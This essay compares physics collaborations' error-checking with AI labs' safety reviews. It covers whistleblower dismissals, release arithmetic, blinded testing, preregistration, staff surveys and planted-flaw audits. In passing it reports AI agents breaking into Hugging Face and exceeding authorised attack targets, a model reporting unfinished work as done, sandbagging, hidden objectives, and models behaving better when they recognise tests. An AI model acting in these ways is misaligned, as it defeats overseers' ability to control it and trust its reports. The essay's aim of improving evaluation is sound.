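More details emerged later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, when they exchanged the messages. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

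Disappearing messages make it hard to establish whether the researchers shared secrets. They could hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence. A recorded channel for discussions with outside experts would have protected both sides, provided employees trusted the company not to search it for signs of disloyalty.

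On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers for sharing safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. The questions included what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

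The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what outside evaluators could see. In September, Altman had promised evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November, when it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models from inside the company. METR has therefore kept its role, at least for now. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the pilot's protocols cover dispute resolution, discussions with employees and publication. The pilot is too new to show whether employees can tell an embedded assessor about a serious doubt without risking their jobs.

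### Do the labs follow their own rules?

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's framework affects what the company does. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to disclose this. The safeguards were also expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. eWeek adds that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

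But some of these measures came after an accident. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. It was still preparing the new version when Astra reached that level. OpenAI had not promised the update, so it did not break a rule. Its staff still had to judge the company's most dangerous model under rules the company had already decided to replace.

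The Hugging Face incident is also a rare example of what can happen to an internal warning. According to the letter from Congress, two employees told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is second-hand, since the letter takes it from the *New York Times*, and it does not show that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. If the account is accurate, the warning reached people who had the power to act and chose not to, so an anonymous reporting channel would not have helped.

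Even basic facts about who does safety work at AI labs are in dispute, whereas anyone can look up who chairs the ATLAS publications committee. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

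Outsiders know even less about the Safety Advisory Group. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article on the 2025 framework, notes that the framework does not name the group's members. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for a release, though it may summarise or redact them. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation. A reader of a system card therefore can't tell whether every adviser supported the release or most of them opposed it.

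Members of Congress have also had trouble getting information. In August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents at both companies. Both replied, but Casar's office called their answers inadequate and said that OpenAI had not released the logs the lawmakers had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A company may have good reasons to withhold logs that could help attackers. Publishing how often executives have overruled their safety advisers seems less likely to help attackers, but OpenAI does not appear to publish that number either.

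## Which differences between physics and AI labs matter most?

An AI lab could copy a physics collaboration's procedures exactly and still get worse results, because those procedures depend partly on conditions that AI labs don't share. One is that a mistake about particles rarely hurts anyone.

### The cost of a mistake

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold writes that physicists deciding whether to announce the discovery of the Higgs boson had to weigh the embarrassment of being wrong against the credit they would miss if they kept quiet and the particle existed. He concludes that they should announce once they are sure enough that the advantages of being right outweigh the risk of being wrong, so how sure they need to be depends on the stakes.

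Grosso and colleagues call a false discovery "scientifically catastrophic", because other researchers would reorganise their work around a particle that isn't there. But later measurements usually correct the mistake, as they did with OPERA's neutrinos. A false safety claim may go unnoticed until people are harmed, and those people may have had no part in the decision.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an AI lab. It should release a model only if:

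probability of serious harm × cost of that harm < benefit of releasing now

Suppose releasing a model now, instead of in three months, is worth $200 million (all figures in this example are invented). Maria and Paul work at the lab and have read the same test results. Both think there is a 1% chance that the model will help somebody carry out a major attack. Maria puts the cost of such an attack at $10 billion, while Paul puts it at $50 billion because he gives more weight to deaths.

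Maria: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million, so release

Paul: 1% × $50 billion = $500 million, so hold back

Maria and Paul agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to release the model. Maria would release it at any probability below 2%, Paul only below 0.4%. More testing can settle their disagreement only if it moves the estimate below 0.4% or above 2%. If the new estimate is 0.8%, they will still disagree, however carefully the lab blinded its tests and reviewed the results. Blinding and internal review can improve the estimate, but they don't determine how much weight Maria and Paul should give a death.

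The rule also assumes that waiting removes the danger, which it may not. Suppose three months of work would cut the probability only from 1% to 0.7%. By Paul's estimate, waiting would then avoid $150 million of expected harm but cost $200 million, so even he should favour releasing now. If the work would cut the probability to 0.2%, waiting would avoid $400 million of expected harm, and he should favour waiting. Anyone who asks for more time therefore needs to explain what the lab would do with it.

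The benefit and the harm also go to different people. The company collects the $200 million, but the public would bear most of the harm. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, Paul's $500 million would cost it $50 million. That is less than the $200 million it would gain, so a company that considered only its own interests would release the model.

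Nobody can look up the right figure for the cost of harm either. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to express the labs' thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities as expected harm per year. They start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If estimates of existing harm span a factor of ten, estimates for a kind of attack that has never happened will probably vary even more. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to derive a threshold.

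The consequences of an error also determine how much testing is enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a lab thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to an unacceptable 1% of prompts or an acceptable 0.5%. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the lab needs 915 tests in a row without a harmful answer. If it is only 10 times as bad, 458 are enough. If both harm rates were a hundred times lower, the lab would need 92,097 clean tests at the 100-to-1 ratio, while the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

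A five-sigma rule would set how sure a lab must be that a risk is below some limit, but not what that limit should be. To show with five-sigma confidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%, a lab would need about 1,500 tests with no harmful results, compared with about 300 for 95% confidence. Even then, 1% could be far too high a rate for helping with a biological weapon.

Even physicists don't all accept a single threshold. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* suggests 3 sigma for some processes that theory already predicts, but more than 8 for faster-than-light neutrinos, which is higher than the significance OPERA reported. Physicists also disagree about what the five-sigma rule is for. Grosso and colleagues trace it partly to the consequences of a false discovery, while *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) says the rule is not designed to compensate for those consequences.

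### Waiting or releasing by default

A physics paper stays unpublished unless someone approves it. A member can delay it by asking an awkward question, because the authors have to answer. An AI lab facing competition has often already set a launch date, so a person with doubts has to persuade somebody to move it.

LIGO spent about four months checking its first detection. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, the company would release about seven more models in the time LIGO took to check one detection.

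The comparison is a little unfair because LIGO was claiming to have observed something nobody had observed before, whereas CMS submits more than six ordinary papers a month. A company can also test several models at the same time. Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index, so some of the predecessor's safety testing may still have been relevant. The length of each model's testing, and whether a doubt can extend it, would be more informative than the interval between releases.

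AI labs sometimes miss their own launch dates, though not necessarily out of caution. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's flagship model, due in June, had still not appeared by early September.

Competition changes the numbers in the release rule. Suppose Paul learns that a rival will release a similar model next week. Waiting would now cost his company $400 million, because customers would switch. It would also prevent less harm, because attackers could use the rival's model, so Paul lowers his estimate from $500 million to $250 million. He now favours release. If someone at the rival reasons the same way, both models come out, although Paul would have preferred both companies to wait.

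Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which acknowledges that no lab can slow down alone. ATLAS and CMS also compete, but they share a five-sigma threshold, whereas each AI lab writes its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company with weaker thresholds pressures the others to match it.

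Even so, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models a week earlier.

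This is good evidence that internal concerns can stop a release even at a lab with strong rivals. It is less clear whether they would prevail against an executive determined to release the model, since OpenAI's leaders may have agreed with the researchers from the start. The company may also have lost fairly little by the decision, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in Artificial Analysis' rankings by mid-November. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

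A compulsory waiting period would give people at a lab time to object without having to ask for it, as ALICE's ten working days for comments do for its members. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90. But the rule would not cover every danger. It would probably have allowed the cybersecurity test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

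### Who employs the dissenter?

Most members of a physics collaboration work for their own universities or institutes. A spokesperson can't dismiss a physicist who works for a university in another country. In an AI lab, the people who want a release, the people who review it and the people who object usually all have the same employer. That employer sets their pay, controls their access to the evidence and can dismiss them, as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

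Staff often own shares in the company as well. Suppose an engineer has shares worth $2 million and expects a delay to reduce their value by 5%. If she argues for the delay and wins, she can expect to lose $100,000, on top of any damage to her career. Owning shares can also make people careful, since a disaster could make the shares worthless. But the engineer can't lose more than $2 million on hers, however much harm the model does.

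Physicists also have a stake in their results. The members of LIGO's Detection Committee would share the credit for a discovery, and the embarrassment if other scientists showed it was false. But an AI lab can profit from a false safety claim for years if nobody happens to misuse the model.

Having a single employer matters most for refusing to sign and for minority reports, because both require people to object under their own names. It also weakens internal review, since every reviewer ultimately answers to the same executives. It matters less for blinding, which doesn't require anyone to defy an employer.

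A petition is not a good substitute for these procedures. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the Pacing the Frontier petition, so employees who signed it were not necessarily going against the company.

### What outsiders can check

ATLAS and CMS both detected the Higgs boson, and each result supported the other because the two experiments measured the same particle with different detectors. Two AI labs that test their own models don't check each other in this way, because one model may be safe and the other dangerous. Outsiders can repeat a lab's tests only if they have its model, and before release only the lab can provide it.

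Repeating the work should be easier than in physics in one respect, because a lab can give an evaluator access to exactly the model it tested, whereas nobody is going to build a second Large Hadron Collider to check the first. The difficulty is getting the lab's permission. An evaluator that will need permission again for the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but there are doubts about how independent the field is.

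Labs often publish too little for outsiders to check even the arithmetic. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful results and tests. Exact figures can also be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out how often a single response would be harmful.

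When outsiders can check so little, a minority report from inside the lab is more valuable, as it is for the Event Horizon Telescope.

### Secrecy and security

Physics collaborations keep drafts and data private for a while, but a leaked CMS paper would not help anyone carry out an attack. Some evidence about AI models is dangerous in itself. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. An employee who thought the company was underestimating this danger could not responsibly publish the best evidence, the flaws themselves, until somebody had fixed them.

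Security therefore limits how far AI labs can use reviews in which thousands of members can read a draft. A lab can't safely send the details of a biological weapons test to its whole staff, so it misses the kind of help non-specialists gave Weber's team at CMS.

Labs also keep secrets for commercial reasons, which outsiders can struggle to distinguish from security reasons. It is useful to ask whether a disclosure would help an attacker or only a competitor. The number of tests behind a safety claim, for instance, would usually help neither very much.

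### Where AI labs have the advantage

An AI lab can run a model again the same evening with different instructions, whereas LIGO could not repeat the signal it detected in September 2015, which lasted a fraction of a second. If two colleagues at a lab disagree about a test, repeating it may take less time than arguing about it.

Repeated tests provide less information than they seem to if the prompts resemble each other. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of 25 and the model tends to respond similarly within each family, so 2,100 prompts would provide only about as much information as 620 independent ones.

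AI labs can also act faster. A chief executive can stop a launch in an afternoon, whereas a collaboration board may not meet for weeks. This speed helps a dissenter only if the chief executive agrees or somebody else has the power to stop the launch.

A lab can also choose who gets a model. Anterola and colleagues adjust their estimates of expected harm for the type of release. They multiply by 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers and by less than 1 if only trusted customers can. If anyone can download the weights, the multiplier can be greater than 1. Suppose that Maria and Paul's lab, with no rival about to launch, could limit its model to vetted security companies. This would cut the expected harm to a tenth but leave only $80 million of the benefit:

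| | Benefit | Expected harm, according to Maria | Expected harm, according to Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | $200 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Vetted companies only | $80 million | $10 million | $50 million |

Maria would still prefer a public release, but both now think a restricted one is better than none. They can proceed without agreeing on what an attack would cost.

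*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also supports restricted release, based on a mathematical game between attackers and defenders. Giving a new model to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on the model. But this result assumes that attackers remain one generation behind, which would not be true if somebody stole the new model.

Governments can ask for restrictions too. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time.

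A lab can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't take back what users have already learned from it. It can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so a lab that plans to publish a model's weights has to deal with safety objections before the release.

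## Could blinding, separate teams and planted tests be used on safety claims?

Blinded analyses, separate assessments and planted tests should be easier for an AI lab to adopt than minority reports, because employees can take part in them without defying anyone. Researchers have tried parts of all three on AI models, but no lab appears to have blinded a whole safety decision or tested its whole release review with a planted flaw.

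### How a lab could blind a safety test

The steps below adapt the physicists' method to a test of dangerous abilities. No lab is known to follow all of them.

1. Before the new model is ready, the testers write down the tasks, the number of attempts at each, the scoring method and the score that would count as dangerous. They leave a dated copy with somebody outside the team and keep the tasks from the people who train the model.
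2. They rehearse the whole analysis on an older model and fix whatever goes wrong.
3. They mix the new model's transcripts with transcripts from older models and remove the names before graders see them.
4. Reviewers approve the analysis while the scores are still hidden. Only then does anybody find out which scores belong to the new model.

Removing the model names matters most for borderline answers, because a grader who knows that an answer comes from a model due for launch next week may give it the benefit of the doubt. If the new model has a recognisable style, graders may still be able to identify its transcripts. The lab can check by asking them to guess which transcripts came from the new model. The blinding has failed if they guess right much more often than chance.

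Physicists can leave a result hidden for months, but a tester who sees a model stealing passwords shouldn't have to wait for the unblinding to report it. The lab would need somebody outside the analysis who sees all the results as they come in and can stop the test.

### How a fail can become a pass

Suppose a lab decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes 10% or more of 200 dangerous tasks. The model gets three attempts at each task, but nobody has written down how to score them. Once the results are in, four methods look reasonable:

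| Scoring method | Result | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count a task if the model completes it at least once | 24 of 200 = 12.0% | No |
| The same, but leave out 10 tasks with software faults, 6 of which the model completed | 18 of 190 = 9.5% | Yes |
| Count a task only if the model completes it at least twice | 17 of 200 = 8.5% | Yes |
| Count a task if the model completes it at least once, allowing one hint | 31 of 200 = 15.5% | No |

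A manager who hopes to launch on time can now sincerely argue that the faulty tasks should never have counted. If the model had scored 8% with the first method, probably nobody would have looked for faulty tasks.

This becomes more likely when there are more methods to choose from. Suppose a model that should fail has a 20% chance of scoring under the limit with any one method. If the four methods were independent, the chance that at least one would put it under the limit would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The real figure would be lower because all four methods score the same attempts, but it would still be more than 20%.

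A similar problem arose in a real test, in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up a piece of code and treats a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The choice of scaffold determined whether the model passed the 300-fold threshold. Anthropic published both numbers. When it assesses dangerous capabilities, it also counts the scores of every version of the model it tested, including the highest, which leaves less room to pick a convenient score.

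### What researchers and labs have tried

Preregistration means recording a method before seeing the results. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes personalised content, fixed its data, scoring rules and stopping rules before the formal test and kept every failed attempt. Under its rules, researchers can learn from a test set they have seen, but they can't tune a later version of the system on it and then present the same test as fresh evidence.

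In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. They then ran the protocol on six models that came out later. Nobody can tune a method to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a lab could protect its safety tests the same way, since it usually knows that another model is coming.

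*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences do not require preregistration, and that researchers in other fields recommend it although it can make projects longer and more stressful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI tests, asks whether a public, dated plan existed before anyone built the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to list possible failures before collecting data, and to disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to a model.

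Anthropic already hides the answers from the model in some of its biology tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of a virus's outer shell, and the model had to predict which would assemble correctly. It had no labelled examples and could submit its predictions to Dyno only once per attempt, so it couldn't adjust them after seeing a score. In another Dyno test, Anthropic added new measures that distinguished better between recent models, but still applied its pass marks to the original measures.

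Anthropic was less consistent in a trial in which experts used a model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Fewer critical mistakes in the plans indicate a more capable and more worrying model. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 mistakes out of 18 would be an important signal. In the system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, it lowered the mark to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, which is above both marks. But *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of a later system card, gives that model's average as 4.3, which is below the old mark but above the new one. Anthropic announced the change two months before that card came out, and there is no sign that it moved the mark to suit the later model. A dated public record of each pass mark, with the reason for any change, would let readers check whether a mark had been moved to suit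 a model.

The time limit also varied. Experts made 8.4 critical mistakes in two days with Opus 4, 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. Experts with more time made fewer mistakes, so Opus 4.6 may have looked less helpful than Opus 4.5 only because its users had a day less. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences. Setting the same time limit for every model in advance would have removed this doubt.

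### Staff surveys and one-sided questions

Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research have largely stopped being useful, because recent models pass most of them. For Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. If it could, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

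Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already had a section on a staff survey, and the next few cards show how the method changed:

| Model | Staff surveyed | Pass mark | Worrying answers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | Under half say it can replace a junior researcher, and median productivity gain is below 3× | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None reported |
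| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of jobs | None set in advance | 2 said it could already do the job; 3 said it probably could within three months | All 5 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | None given | 1 said it could already do the job; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | None |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic contacted the five people who had given worrying answers to clarify what they meant, because several had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model could not handle a week-long task even with help. According to the card, all five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and the final result was 0 of 16.

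But the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too. If two of the five who answered yes and two of the 11 who answered no had misread it, asking only the first group again would reduce the yes answers from five to three. Asking everyone again would leave the total at five, because two people would switch in each direction. Following up only with those who answered yes can lower the count but never raise it, however fair the conversations are. This is the same mistake as checking a measurement for errors only when it looks too high.

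In a blinded version, an interviewer who hadn't seen the first answers would ask all 16 the same clarifying questions, and the lab would count only the answers they gave afterwards. Defining the threshold clearly and testing the wording on a few people first would be simpler still.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also found that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was that 15 people thought the model probably wouldn't qualify and one hadn't said. It noted that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have reported that none of them thought the model could do the job. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

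The wording may have influenced people as well. Staff knew that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both this and the follow-ups minor problems, and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more worried about "groupthink and professional/social pressure".

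Anthropic didn't need to change anyone's answer. Five of 16 is 31%, and the median productivity gain was 100%, or 2×, so the original answers would have satisfied the rule Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5 three months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked slightly different questions of different kinds of staff. Still, a fixed rule would have let Anthropic publish the awkward answers and reach the same conclusion.

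For Mythos Preview, Anthropic left the survey answers as they were, though it said it suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents. It described the results as consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objects that the answers could also fit the model being one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it and how seriously the company takes the results.

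By June 2026, Anthropic was basing its judgement mainly on its staff's everyday experience of the models. It searched 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 for mistakes. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. The model's card also describes sessions that went well, which gives readers a fairer picture than a list of failures. But people make such mistakes too, and the count doesn't show how often a new researcher would make them.

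Anthropic could answer that with a blinded comparison. It could give the same tasks to the model and to recently hired researchers, remove the names, and ask senior staff which work met the standard for the job. This would take more work than a survey, but it would measure the model's ability instead of people's opinions about it.

### Two groups, one model

To use separate teams, a lab would give its own testers and an outside group the same version of a model and the same definition of a dangerous ability. The two groups would work without contact, and each would seal its conclusion and level of confidence before seeing the other's. They would then publish both conclusions and try to explain any difference.

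Some differences between the teams' results would come from their test set-ups. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, the model scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. If the limit had been 60%, two competent groups could have reached opposite conclusions. Once both groups have reported, each should also run the other's set-up.

No published assessment seems to follow this design. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report comes closest to a public disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report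 of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

However, METR worked with Anthropic rather than separately. It read Anthropic's argument first, discussed it with staff in a shared channel and showed them its draft. This contact helped METR find the missing survey answer, which a team working alone would never have seen. But a reviewer who starts from the lab's argument may also accept its assumptions, so ideally, a lab would have one group review its case and another start from scratch.

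The June assessment of Mythos 5 shows how a difference in confidence can get lost. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. It thought the model was probably unable to automate long research projects reliably, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic published these reservations and said it interpreted METR's findings as consistent with its own. They were consistent, but METR's conclusion was more tentative than Anthropic's, which was that the model does not cross the threshold. If both groups had to give a probability, readers could see how far apart they were.

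In September METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one of the company's researchers. METR concluded that the model was still below expert level in research judgement, and noted that the researcher had the same impression. That agreement would be stronger evidence if METR had recorded its own opinion before the interview.

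METR did question one of Anthropic's numbers, the staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic put the overall effect on its progress at less than double. METR suspected that the staff's estimate was too high, partly repeating its earlier doubts about whether people can judge how much AI helps them. It didn't produce its own figure, so the size of any error is unknown. The doubt was reassuring because a smaller productivity gain would mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress less. Separate assessments can show that a lab has overstated a danger as well as understated one.

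### Planting a flaw in a model

Planted tests are the best developed of the three procedures in AI. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim. They taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

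Four teams then examined the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and studying the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. This suggests that an outside evaluator with ordinary access might miss such a flaw, but only one team was limited in this way, and it may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

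Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and made 10 guesses about what was wrong with it. Another AI checked whether any guess was right.

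With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 22.3% with one that altered the target's internal signals to make the target more honest.

The result also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they used documents describing it, the best tool found it in up to 86.6% of attempts. When they used conversations demonstrating it, the tool helped much less, and the stronger training against confession removed most of the remaining benefit. A lab that wanted a flattering result could plant flaws that are easy to find, so the people who plant them should be independent of the testers and use several methods, including some the testers haven't seen.

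The test was lenient in other ways. The agent knew there was something to find, and all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so it never had to declare a model clean. People would soon stop listening to a real reviewer who raised 10 suspicions about every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder contest. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a second team could not reliably tell those models from the honest ones.

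### Would a planted flaw get through the whole review?

All these experiments test the investigators. When LIGO planted the Big Dog signal, it also tested the committees, the arguments over wording and the final vote. There appears to be no published case of an AI lab testing a release decision this way.

A lab's review has several stages at which people could catch a mistake. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, a separate stress-testing team criticised it, and the chief executive and responsible scaling officer then decided which safeguards applied. Suppose the testers catch 60% of planted flaws, the next team catches half of the rest, and the two decision-makers catch a tenth of what remains:

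0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

About 18% of the flaws would get through. But if the later reviewers read only the testers' summary, they can't notice a fault in a test that the summary describes as sound, and the figure would be close to the 40% that the testers missed. A lab can't know which figure applies without testing the whole review chain.

Based on LIGO's experience, one proposal is that the chair of the board's safety committee could authorise two or three people to plant a flaw, and keep a sealed description of it. They might give the testers a copy of the model with a hidden behaviour, or alter the scoring software so that it counts crashed attempts as safe refusals. The review would then run as usual, while the lab records who noticed what and whether anybody acted on it. The chair would open the sealed description after the decision-makers have reached a conclusion but before any release,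 and the lab would repeat the affected tests without the flaw.

Most reviews should contain no planted flaw, so that reviewers also have the chance to approve sound work. The lab would need to repeat the exercise many times, because even if its reviewers caught all of the first ten planted flaws, it could say with 95% confidence only that they catch more than about 74% of such flaws.

Real mistakes already provide some evidence of how well reviews catch errors. The statement that none of the 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold passed through Anthropic's internal reviews, but METR then found that one person hadn't answered. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 card gave a training speedup of 16.53× instead of the correct 22.33×. The wrong figure matches the published score for Opus 4.5, so someone may have copied it from there.

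A fault in the same test lasted longer. The score depended partly on which type of processor ran the test, and this had affected every earlier run. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, the scores changed by between −0.5% and +59%. It published the old and new figures side by side. None of these errors changed a safety decision, but they show that mistakes can get through several stages of review. Labs could keep a list of such mistakes and note which stage should have caught each one.

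### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a muon, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Hiding the scores from the testers doesn't prevent the model from detecting the test.

The second part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't say so. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki article on the later model, reports that this model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists findings on test recognition among the reasons to be cautious about tests that show no failures.

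A model might misbehave in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the tests, 300 trials would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one incident. If it recognised 90% of them, the rate in testing would fall to 0.1%, and 300 trials would have a 74% chance of revealing none. Preregistering the test or having a second team repeat the analysis would not help, because the model would still behave well in the tests it recognised.

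Planted flaws have the opposite weakness. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to hide one behaviour, which may be easier or harder to find than one that a model picks up by accident and hides because it has detected that it is being examined.

Labs can make tests more realistic. Anthropic used real company code in its tests of Mythos 5, and these seemed hard for the model to distinguish from ordinary work. Anthropic also looked for misbehaviour in actual use inside the company. It concluded that test recognition was unlikely to have undermined its overall assessment, but it expects the problem to grow. Monitoring real use is a more direct check, but it finds problems only after the model has had a chance to cause harm.

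### Threats nobody thought of, and deadlines

Testers can set a pass mark only for dangers they have thought of, and can plant only flaws they know how to make. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model stuck on a difficult task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards. That result would have been a very clear warning, but nobody had built the test before the incident.

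GPT-6 Astra went beyond its target in 0% of cases. Six days after publishing the model's system card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which tests it had built after training. Readers need to know when the tests were built because a model can learn to pass a test that resembles its training without becoming safer elsewhere.

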